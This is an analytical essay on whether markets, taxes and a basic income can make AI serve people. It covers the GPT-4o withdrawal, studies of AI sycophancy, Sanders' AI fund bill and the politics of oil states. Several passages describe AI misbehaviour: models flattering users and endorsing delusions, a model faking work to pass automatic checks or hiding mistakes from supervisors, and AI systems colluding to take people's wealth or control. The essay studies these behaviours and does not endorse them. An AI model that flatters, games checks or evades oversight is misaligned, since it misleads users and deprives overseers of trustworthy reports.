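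Altman gave way the next day and promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By 12 August all of them could choose it again. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Warmth was one issue, but the software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer had also broken on launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to a post by Altman that Willison (2025) reproduced.

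OpenAI (2026) says the protests also helped shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities, gave more help with creative ideas and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. By late January 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates how many people wanted it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers kept it inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and software companies could still pay to use it after that.

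This is good evidence that customers can influence a developer, since a minority of them got a product back within days and affected what OpenAI built next. But users who couldn't pay did not get the model back. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had also acknowledged, in a post that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, so the people who most wanted the model may have included some of those it served worst.

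### Do people prefer AI that flatters them?

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

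In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of their actions. Those who received approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of the AI's answers 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. The version of the research published in *Science* (Cheng et al., 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people. Approval had similar effects when people only imagined a conflict, and whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a person made no clear difference to their judgement.

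However, the disapproving AI had instructions to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not whether they prefer approval to balanced advice.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which one they would like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI more often mentioned objective advice.

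Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Users of the flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate test with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the flattering AI were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than those who talked to the neutral AI. So some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have come from the AI that condemned people.

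The demand for flattery also seems to have a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy first lower on respect, satisfaction and trust than the ordinary version, but they rated the two versions told to flatter people more no higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, in which the user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent, and the more extreme of the two flattering versions 9 per cent.

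Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence that flattery may do less harm than people fear. They gave 1,510 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. An ordinary AI then raised considerations, 62 per cent of which supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the AI to push them apart. People evidently learned something from the AI despite the flattery. A version that flattered them more had no clear effect on their choices, and they found it slightly less useful.

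Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models. All of them produced more arguments for the user's view than against it, but the imbalance has not grown since 2024.

Most of these decisions were about money, and the conversations lasted no more than four minutes. Flattery might do more damage in a long conversation about a failing marriage. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the fear that competition will produce ever more flattery. Developers seem to have settled near the amount users like, though that may still be more than is good for them.

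### What people choose and what is good for them

Flattery is one example of a wider gap between what people reward and what serves them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes favoured answers with this potential to distort.

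It is not obvious who should decide what is good for another person. The person who said GPT-4o had helped with depression may well have been right. One test that respects people's own judgement is whether they later regret what they did. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent personal messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up clicked when the draft appeared would not record that regret.

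Developers have some reason to curb flattery themselves. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a team that runs a public chatbot reports that people often clicked thumbs-up when the chatbot thanked them or wished them good night at the end of a conversation. Training directly on those clicks would have rewarded flattery. After a failed experiment, the team used the clicks only to help rank possible answers. Flattery can also drive people away. Some users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) noticed it, blamed the company's wish to keep them engaged, and limited their use of ChatGPT to practical tasks.

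Spreading purchasing power more evenly would mostly leave this gap as it is, because more people would influence training, but through the same clicks and renewals.

Recipients might be served slightly better if they moved from free versions with adverts to paid subscriptions. Long conversations give a company more chances to show adverts, but under a fixed monthly fee they mainly use up computing power. This could matter for vulnerable users. *Characterizing the spiral* cites research in which chatbots that endorsed people's delusions tended to have longer conversations with them. But subscribers who feel understood are more likely to renew, so companies would still have some incentive to validate what users say.

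Experience with AI may protect people from its flattery better than money does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the AI brought people who used such tools at least once a week closer together than it brought occasional users, perhaps because regular users had learned to discount the flattery.

### Faults that buyers cannot see

Customers can reward only the quality they can observe. Suppose one model gives tenants correct legal advice 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent. A tenant who asks ten questions a year would struggle to tell which model is better, while a large insurer that uses the same models and checks 1,000 answers could.

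| | Correct 99 per cent of the time | Correct 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a tenant gets no wrong answers | 90 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Wrong answers the insurer can expect to find | 10 | 50 |

Most tenants who used the worse model would never encounter a mistake, so they would see nothing wrong with it even if they could recognise every mistake. The insurer would notice the difference at once, but it would look only for mistakes that cost it money.

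People may not recognise flattery as a fault either. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one.

Sellers can profit from what buyers can't see. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, using the choices of simulated customers as the reward. After one kind of training, one model's pitches won about 56 per cent of comparisons with those from its earlier version. Real people preferred the new pitches at about the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, despite instructions to stay truthful, and the customers' choices did not prevent this.

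Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. If the allegations are true, parents could hardly have discovered these faults by trying the product for an evening.

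Spreading purchasing power more evenly could widen this gap, because developers would earn more of their revenue from people who each see only a few answers. Recipients could pay for independent tests, and ten cents a year from each American adult would raise $27 million. But anyone could read the results without paying, so many people would probably let others pay.

### Harm to people who are not customers

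When someone asks an AI about a quarrel with a friend, the friend has no say in the advice. In Cheng and colleagues' research, 75 per cent of people who had read or heard disapproval apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. A customer may therefore be delighted with advice that makes them less likely to apologise to the friend.

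El and Zou trained two models to write popular social media posts and found a similar problem in one of them. The share of its posts containing false information rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent as the posts became more popular. In the other model the share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, so training for popularity does not always increase falsehood. People misled by false posts may never have paid the company that published them or the developer whose model wrote them.

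Suppose a misleading post earns a company $10,000 and costs 1,000 readers $20 each. The readers lose twice as much as the company gains, but none of them has reason to spend more than $20 to stop it. The AI developer gets feedback only from the company, which is happy with the post.

A basic income would do little about this. It would give the readers more money, which would make them more profitable to mislead, but it wouldn't make anyone pay for their losses. They could boycott the developer if they were already its customers and knew its model had written the post. More often, they would need a government to make companies liable for the harm, as the states are trying to do in their claims about violence.

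### High scores without real help

Even if customers wanted what was good for everyone and could see every fault in a finished product, training might not produce AI that serves people well. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in a November 2026 lecture of a high risk that AI will take control from people within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

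Suppose a model is learning to settle insurance claims and gets a reward whenever a file passes an automatic check. The model can pass the check by investigating the claim or by filling in the form as if it had. The check can't distinguish between them, so training rewards both. If faking the investigation succeeds more often, training makes faking more common.

The same can happen when people or a reward model judge the answers. Suppose that one answer in 100 is wrong but unusually convincing, and scores one point higher than an honest answer. With a weak penalty (k = 0.25), the earlier formula for training with a reward model multiplies the odds of the convincing wrong answer by e⁴, or about 55, so it makes up more than a third of all answers. The model would appear to have improved because its scores would be higher, even though nobody wanted this result.

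The gap between what a developer wants and what training produces becomes more dangerous as AI does work that people cannot easily check. A capable system that pursues high scores could earn them by hiding its mistakes from its supervisors or by interfering with how they measure its work. Spreading purchasing power more evenly could change what the developer wants the model to do, but it would not affect whether training achieves it.

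### Incentive and ability

A developer may fail to serve people because it has no incentive to, or because it doesn't know how. Naveed and Fain's experiment is an example of weak incentives. Changing the model's instructions was enough to make it stand by correct answers, but participants liked the result less. If people came to value that kind of honesty and had money to spend, a developer could supply it right away.

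The April 2025 update was more a failure of ability than of incentive. OpenAI's own published rules discouraged flattery, and the company had good reason to avoid an embarrassing withdrawal, but its tests did not detect the problem. OpenAI could fix it easily because ordinary users could see the flattery and the previous version was still available. If a model had learned to write convincing but false reports about its work, users might not complain, and the previous version might have the same fault.

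Commercial pressure can make AI somewhat more reliable. An insurer that loses $500 on each mistake will pay for a more reliable model, and the developer can spend some of that revenue on better ways to check AI's work. But as long as customers can't tell a reliable model from one that only seems reliable, both will sell equally well, and the second may be cheaper to make and quicker to release.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct even flattery, which is comparatively easy to measure. They suggest that regulators require pre-release audits of how models behave. People living on a basic income would have to win such a rule as voters rather than as customers, against companies that might prefer to release their models sooner.

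## Would the payments last once people have little to bargain with?

People living on a basic income would need political power to protect that income and to win rules such as audits of AI models. Premise 6 is that the government would keep paying them. The main objection to this premise has four steps.

1. Governments have looked after people largely because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers.
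2. AI that can do nearly all work ends that need.
3. A tax on AI developers that funds a basic income frees the government from relying on people's money, and makes people rely on the government's.
4. A government in that position will sooner or later cut the payments or use them to control people.

### Why governments look after people

Kulveit and colleagues argue for the first two steps. Governments that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and those that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator has to staff the police, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may constrain governments more than elections do. AI could end it by generating revenue and doing the work of officials and soldiers, and could also help governments stop protests before they start.

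Retired people in rich countries mostly don't work, fight or strike, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions, so needing people can't be the only reason governments support them. Retired people vote, and workers who expect to retire have a reason to support them. After full automation there would be no such workers, but nearly every voter would be living on the payment.

Governments also differ widely in how they choose to treat their workers, even when they need them about equally. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) compares countries by their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. In 2019 the figure before taxes and benefits was almost the same in the United States (0.505), Britain (0.508) and Finland (0.512). Taxes and benefits reduced it to 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland.

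### The burden shifts to the state

A basic income would protect people from the economy by making them depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues write that "the burden of aligning the economy is simply shifted onto the state", where aligning means keeping it in line with what people want. In their view, the state would gain economic leverage over people as they lost their influence over it. A government could, for example, stop paying anyone who joined a banned demonstration. An employer can dismiss a worker for the same reason today, but the worker can look for another job.

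Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies care about people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. Once AI brings in the money, governments lose their incentive to spend on schools, health or a basic income. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that seems to afflict many countries rich in oil or minerals.

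Their two reasons imply a simple rule. A purely selfish government keeps paying only if

cost of the payments < revenue lost by stopping + added risk of losing power × value of power.

The country of 10 million from the first section spends $60 billion a year on its basic income. Suppose its rulers value staying in power at $400 billion a year. The other figures are also invented.

| If the government stops paying | Before automation, no elections | After automation, no elections | After automation, free elections |
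|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost through strikes and poor health | $40 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Added risk of losing power | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Cost of that risk | $40 billion | $4 billion | $160 billion |
| Total cost of stopping | $80 billion | $4 billion | $160 billion |
| Money saved | $60 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion |

The dictator stops paying after automation and the elected government doesn't, so the payments then depend on whether elections survive. Automation could weaken elections too, by making governments less dependent on people's cooperation. A president who wants to ignore an election result today needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers to go along with it, but one with AI officials and AI soldiers may not need them to.

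Drago and Laine add that a country taxing AI to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that don't. In the earlier example of a machine-only economy, payments to people greatly slowed growth. But real economies would also run into other limits, and a country can be safe without having the largest economy.

Real governments aren't purely selfish either. Foreign aid is a useful test of whether goodwill alone can sustain payments, because the people who receive it cannot vote in the donor country and pay it no tax. The United States began its main programme for treating HIV abroad in 2003 and funded it for more than 20 years. In 2025 it cut this and other aid within weeks, and the recipients had no way to stop it. Simon Lermen's *Universal basic income in an AGI future* cites a projection of about 600,000 deaths from the cuts and notes that Elon Musk, who helped make them, has also promised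 everyone a "universal high income". The government later reversed some of the cuts.

### What oil states show

Some governments already live on money that most of their people did little to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's score five years earlier. Relying on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Farming employs many more people than oil, so this fits the idea that governments respond to people whose work they need.

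Ross suggests several ways oil money could have this effect. The government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can buy support with public spending, or pay for a larger security force. A basic income funded by AI would be public spending on a scale few oil states have matched.

Oil did much less harm in richer countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people that begins exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points after five years if income per person started at $800, but only 0.16 points if it started at $8,000.

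In 2011, Haber and Menaldo looked at how each country changed over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil hindered democracy. They used this method because countries with oil may differ from others in ways that researchers can't measure, such as a long history of strong rulers. Ross reports in a footnote that his own result also loses its statistical significance under a similar method.

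In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often as the larger producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments receiving more of the oil money. Foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms.

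Oil seems to have helped autocrats only once their governments collected the profits. This is a problem for supporters of a heavy tax on AI developers, which would likewise send AI profits to the government. But leaving the money with developers is also politically risky, since they could use it to lobby or fund candidates.

Researchers still disagree. Lall (2017) filled in missing data statistically and found support for Andersen and Ross. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil on democracy.

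Better evidence comes from countries where the oil began to run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries for up to 20 years after their production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among these countries. Government revenue also fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive, which fits the idea that oil money had been holding democracy back. The recovery was modest, however. Countries whose production peaked after 1980 mainly stopped falling further behind countries that had no oil.

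AI offers no such way out, because, as Drago and Laine point out, it doesn't run out as oil does.

People can lose democracy and still receive a share of the money. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

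Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in states like Oman largely to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can return to repression once the danger has passed, and that surveillance and armed drones could remove the danger. On their account, a basic income could survive in an autocracy only as long as the ruler found it useful.

Oil money seems to have helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it has turned rich, established democracies into autocracies, which is the worry in countries with large AI developers. But every oil state has needed human soldiers and officials, so their history can't show what happens when a government needs nobody.

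### Does paying tax make people demand more?

The economist Jonathan Weigel tested part of the argument in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and published the results in 2020. The provincial government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods, where most residents had never paid a formal tax. The share of property owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or hand in an assessment of its work, an increase of nearly a third.

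Most of these people had not paid anything, so being asked for money may have been enough to make them want a say. But experiments in Ghana and Uganda by de la Cuesta and colleagues (2021) found that people were about as willing to hold the government to account for oil money or aid as for taxes.

If Weigel's result holds more widely, it favours the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend, because recipients would see the government take a share of everything they bought. The tax would give them a reason to complain but little power. Unlike workers who refuse to pay tax, they would be withholding money that the government had just given them, and it could respond by paying them less.

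### Alaska and Norway

Alaska is a democracy that pays its residents from oil wealth, and it has cut the payment. Its voters created a permanent fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, and the state has paid a yearly dividend since 1982. A law sets the amount by a formula based on the fund's earnings. In 2016, after falling oil prices caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of the full amount under the formula.

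Opponents sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. It held that the constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend, which the legislature has to approve every year like other spending. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends. Legislators still didn't restore them, because the fund's earnings now also pay for schools and other services. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, although the old formula, which is still law, would have produced well over $3,000.

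Alaskans could have kept the full dividend by accepting worse services or the return of the income tax, which the state abolished in 1980. Most of them have other income, so many could live with a smaller cheque. People with no other income would fight much harder to keep the full payment. But a government without wages to tax would have fewer other sources of revenue, so the payment would compete directly with hospitals and the army for money.

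Norway has managed its oil money better than almost any other country. Its fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of it a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. It puts this money into the general budget rather than paying it out in cash.

Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden on why other countries may struggle to copy Norway. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. The United States and Britain would also be old democracies when AI wealth arrived, so the comparison is more encouraging for them than for most countries.

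Norway differs from a country that lives on a basic income because its government still depends on people's work. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, and much of the rest comes from workers, who can strike, leave the country or vote. The government also needs them to keep hospitals open and teach children. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can control a huge source of money while people have other forms of influence, but not whether they could still do so if people lost that influence.

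### If AI systems hold the power

The discussion so far has assumed that humans run the government. Lermen criticizes the usual picture of a basic income for assuming that developers have solved the problem of making AI do what people intend, or at least that AI systems uphold something like today's property rights. If AI ran the police, the army and the news, people could not rebel or easily find out that they had a reason to. Lermen doubts that people would survive to that point, because AI able to run a whole society could also kill everyone if its makers had got its goals wrong.

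Matthew Barnett is more hopeful. An AI system might treat people well because it shares their values or because it gains from cooperating with them, and he thinks the second is much easier to arrange. An AI system that can earn money and own property can buy what it wants, so it has little reason to risk a war. People could live like pensioners on what they own and on welfare payments. Most pensioners couldn't defend themselves, but societies don't make a policy of seizing their property, because that would make everyone's property less safe. AI systems would have the same reason to respect property, since newer models would soon make each of them obsolete.

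A short calculation shows how far this worry could protect people. Suppose people hold a fraction s of all wealth, and AI systems consider taking it and dividing it up. Each AI system's wealth would grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). But the precedent would raise by p the chance that the system later lost everything in the same way. On average, it would gain only if

p < s.

If people hold 20 per cent of all wealth, taking it is profitable unless the precedent raises the risk of further seizures by at least 20 percentage points. If they hold 1 per cent, an increase of one point is enough to protect them. People would therefore be safest when their share of wealth was smallest, which is also when they would be least relevant to the economy.

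Critics reply that AI systems could agree to stop supporting people and still respect one another's property. Very capable systems might be able to reach such an agreement easily and predict that it would set no dangerous precedent. Then p would be close to zero, and even 1 per cent would be worth taking. Barnett answers that there would be no obvious line between people and AI. Many AI systems would be only as capable as their work required, and the weaker ones might fear that they were next. An enormous number of different systems might also find it hard to agree.

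Neither side has much evidence, but the argument from property is weaker for a basic income than for shares or land. Cutting a benefit is ordinary politics, as Alaska showed, and sets no precedent for taking property, so it doesn't alarm other owners the way seizing someone's house would. AI systems that owned most of the economy would also pay most of the tax, so a strict respect for property could give them a reason to oppose the payments. The comparison with pensioners is also weak, because pensioners can vote and have working children who care about them.

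### Could people lock the payments in?

People still have most of their bargaining power, so they could try to use it now to secure payments for later. *Crisis without Collapse* draws on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why a promise wouldn't be enough. Suppose that unrest this year would cost the owners of AI $300 billion. They would promise to pay $100 billion a year for ever to prevent it. But if AI police have made unrest impossible by next year, the owners will have no reason to keep paying. People should therefore use their bargaining power while they have it to win something that is hard to take back, such as the vote or a constitutional right to support.

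An amendment to the United States constitution needs the support of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. If an amendment guaranteed a basic income, any 13 states could block its repeal, but the same rules would make it very hard to pass. Alaska's experience suggests that the amendment should protect the payment and its formula, because politicians can leave a fund intact and still spend its earnings on something else.

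A large independent fund would also help, because the payments would no longer depend on each year's tax revenue. But at Norway's withdrawal rate of 3 per cent a year, paying every American adult $12,000 would require a fund of $108 trillion, more than three times current GDP, so tax revenue would have to cover most of the payments for a long time. A legislature could also change the fund's rules, unless the constitution prevented it.

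Constitutions and funds both rely on someone to carry out a court's orders. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks it fairly likely that democracies will survive and tax the very rich heavily, since voters would no longer need to spare them for the sake of economic growth. He writes that people who expect this could see their role as keeping the government democratic. He suggests, among other things, that the government check which side developers have told their models to obey when the company and the government disagree.

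Making AI obey the government would stop a company from seizing power, but it could make things worse if a president ignored the courts. Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and AI soldiers would need to do the same for constitutional limits to hold. Whether they would depends partly on whose instructions count legally and partly on whether training can make AI follow the law reliably. Keeping people in key army and police posts would be a simpler safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues support required human oversight, limits on what AI may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, though, because countries that gave up some of AI's benefits could lose out to countries that did not.

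*Position* argues that governments should pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But people have the most leverage while they still have jobs, when taxing AI would raise the least money and a basic income seems least urgent. A law can get around this by setting the terms now and letting the payments grow later. Casar's bill already works a little like this, since its tax rates rise with unemployment. A basic income funded by a fixed share of AI profits could start at a few dollars a month and grow as those profits do.

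Alaskans have found that even a well-written formula needs people to defend it. Unions could no longer call an effective strike, so recipients would need other organisations that could sue the government, monitor its budget and turn out voters. These organisations would be easier to build before people came to depend on the payments than after a government had begun to cut them.

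## Would shares, computing power or guaranteed work serve people better than cash?

Recipients would have less to defend if they already owned part of the AI industry. Universal basic capital would give everyone shares in companies, instead of cash or alongside it. Other proposals would give people computing power or a guaranteed job.

| | Income | Keeps up with growth? | Influence on AI developers |
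|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Yes | Only if the law ties it to output or profits | Through purchases |
| Shares in a public fund | Yes, but small at first | Yes, if the companies it owns capture the growth | Through votes that officials cast |
| Shares in each person's name | Yes, until she sells them | Yes, until she sells them | Slight, because the votes are scattered |
| Computing power | Only if she can sell it | Only if it is a share of all capacity | As a user |
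| Guaranteed job | Yes | Only if the wage rises | Little |

### Half the shares of the AI industry

The most ambitious plan for public ownership is Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill whose text he released on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on any AI company once its annual sales from AI passed $200 million. The bill's definition of AI covers data centres, chips, advanced robots and models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. The tax would therefore reach Nvidia, Dell and Tesla as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

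A company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*. The existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, the Treasury would receive an equal number. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business. A company usually could not avoid these rules by moving abroad if most of its shareholders stayed the same.

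Unlike a tax on profits, this one reaches companies that make losses, such as OpenAI, because they can still issue shares.

The shares would go into a fund. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value, less running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the seven commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

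Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. But public stakes also have support on the right. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* reported that President Trump has been exploring voluntary stakes. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reported Vice President JD Vance's statement that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash.

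### How much would the stake pay?

The fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 prices and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The arithmetic is right, since five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. Reason's headline has this as a monthly payment, which is twelve times too much. That $350 billion is about a ninth of what a basic income of $12,000 a year per adult would cost.

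It is less clear where the cash would come from. The fund would own shares, and under the bill it could not be forced to sell them to make payments. If it relied on dividends, the private owners of the other half would receive as much as the public, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. If the fund sold 5 per cent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 to 30 per cent in ten years, and it would lose votes. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law article Sanders cited when he announced the plan, Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares. That works as long as the shares gain value faster than the debt grows.

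AI shares have also fallen, with the PHLX index of chip stocks losing a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. If every company in the fund were worth a quarter less than in June, the fund would hold $5.25 trillion and pay about $770 a person. The real loss since June may be smaller, because share prices reached a record before they fell. OpenAI has no daily share price, so its change in value is uncertain. The bill uses the average of a year's month-end values, so a crash would reduce the payments gradually.

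Sanders' office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no investment to lose. But if the companies' value fell, the fund would bear half the loss and recipients would get less.

Such an income would be hard to live on, but it could serve as insurance. The shares should be worth a great deal if AI replaces workers, and if AI disappoints and the shares fall, people will probably keep their jobs. This protection fails if somebody else gets the gains, and Windfall Trust warns that they may go to businesses that use AI or to consumers. The insurer in the earlier example saved $5 million by replacing its claims handlers and paid the developer only $1 million. Sanders' fund would own half of the developer but no part of the insurer, so it would not share in the insurer's gain.

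OpenAI's own plan would spread the investment more widely. In April 2026, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund, among other ideas. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy, so it could also own part of the insurer. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI as wanting to include citizens who have no investments. A fund with small stakes in many companies would have less say over any one developer, which may be part of its appeal to OpenAI.

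### Why ownership keeps up with growth

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that universal basic capital, unlike a fixed basic income, keeps pace with growth without indexing. If all capital earns 100 units a year and the public owns a tenth of it, the public receives 10 units. If those earnings grow to 1,000 units, the public receives 100 without a legislature having to vote for an increase.

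In theory, a 10 per cent tax on capital income would pay the public as much as owning 10 per cent of the shares. But Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits, and to hide income or move it abroad. Owning shares would protect the public against some of this, because private shareholders also want the company to report its profits honestly and pay them out.

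Ownership stays equal only if people can't sell. Suppose each person had a share that paid $1,000 a year. Someone behind on the rent might sell hers for $20,000 to someone with money to spare, and receive nothing from then on. Growiec and colleagues think people should be unable to transfer or accumulate their holdings, because otherwise the effect on inequality would collapse. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. By contrast, when Congress gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional corporations in 1971, it barred them from selling for 20 years. It later extended the ban, but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

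An owner who can't sell also can't use her share to buy a house or start a business. All she gets is a regular payment, much like a basic income. The main difference is that a share in her name is legally her property, so it is harder to take away than a benefit. Under Sanders' bill, the fund would own every share, so people would not have that protection. Congress would have to approve the payments each year, as Alaska's legislature does with its dividend, and a later Congress could spend all the money on something else.

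RadicalxChange's *Two radical ways to share AI ownership* raises the same concern. It describes a memo, which Amodei and two colleagues at Anthropic commented on, that proposed giving the people whose data trained a model a claim on its profits in proportion to their contribution. The payments might be harder to cut because they would be a debt owed to people rather than a benefit. But a novelist would probably have a much larger claim than a bus driver, and people who had written nothing online might have none.

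### Votes instead of purchases

Cash lets people influence AI training only through what they buy. After full automation, direct spending on AI by people on a basic income might make up little more than 1 per cent of developers' revenue. A fund with half the votes in a company would keep those votes even if recipients bought nothing from the company.

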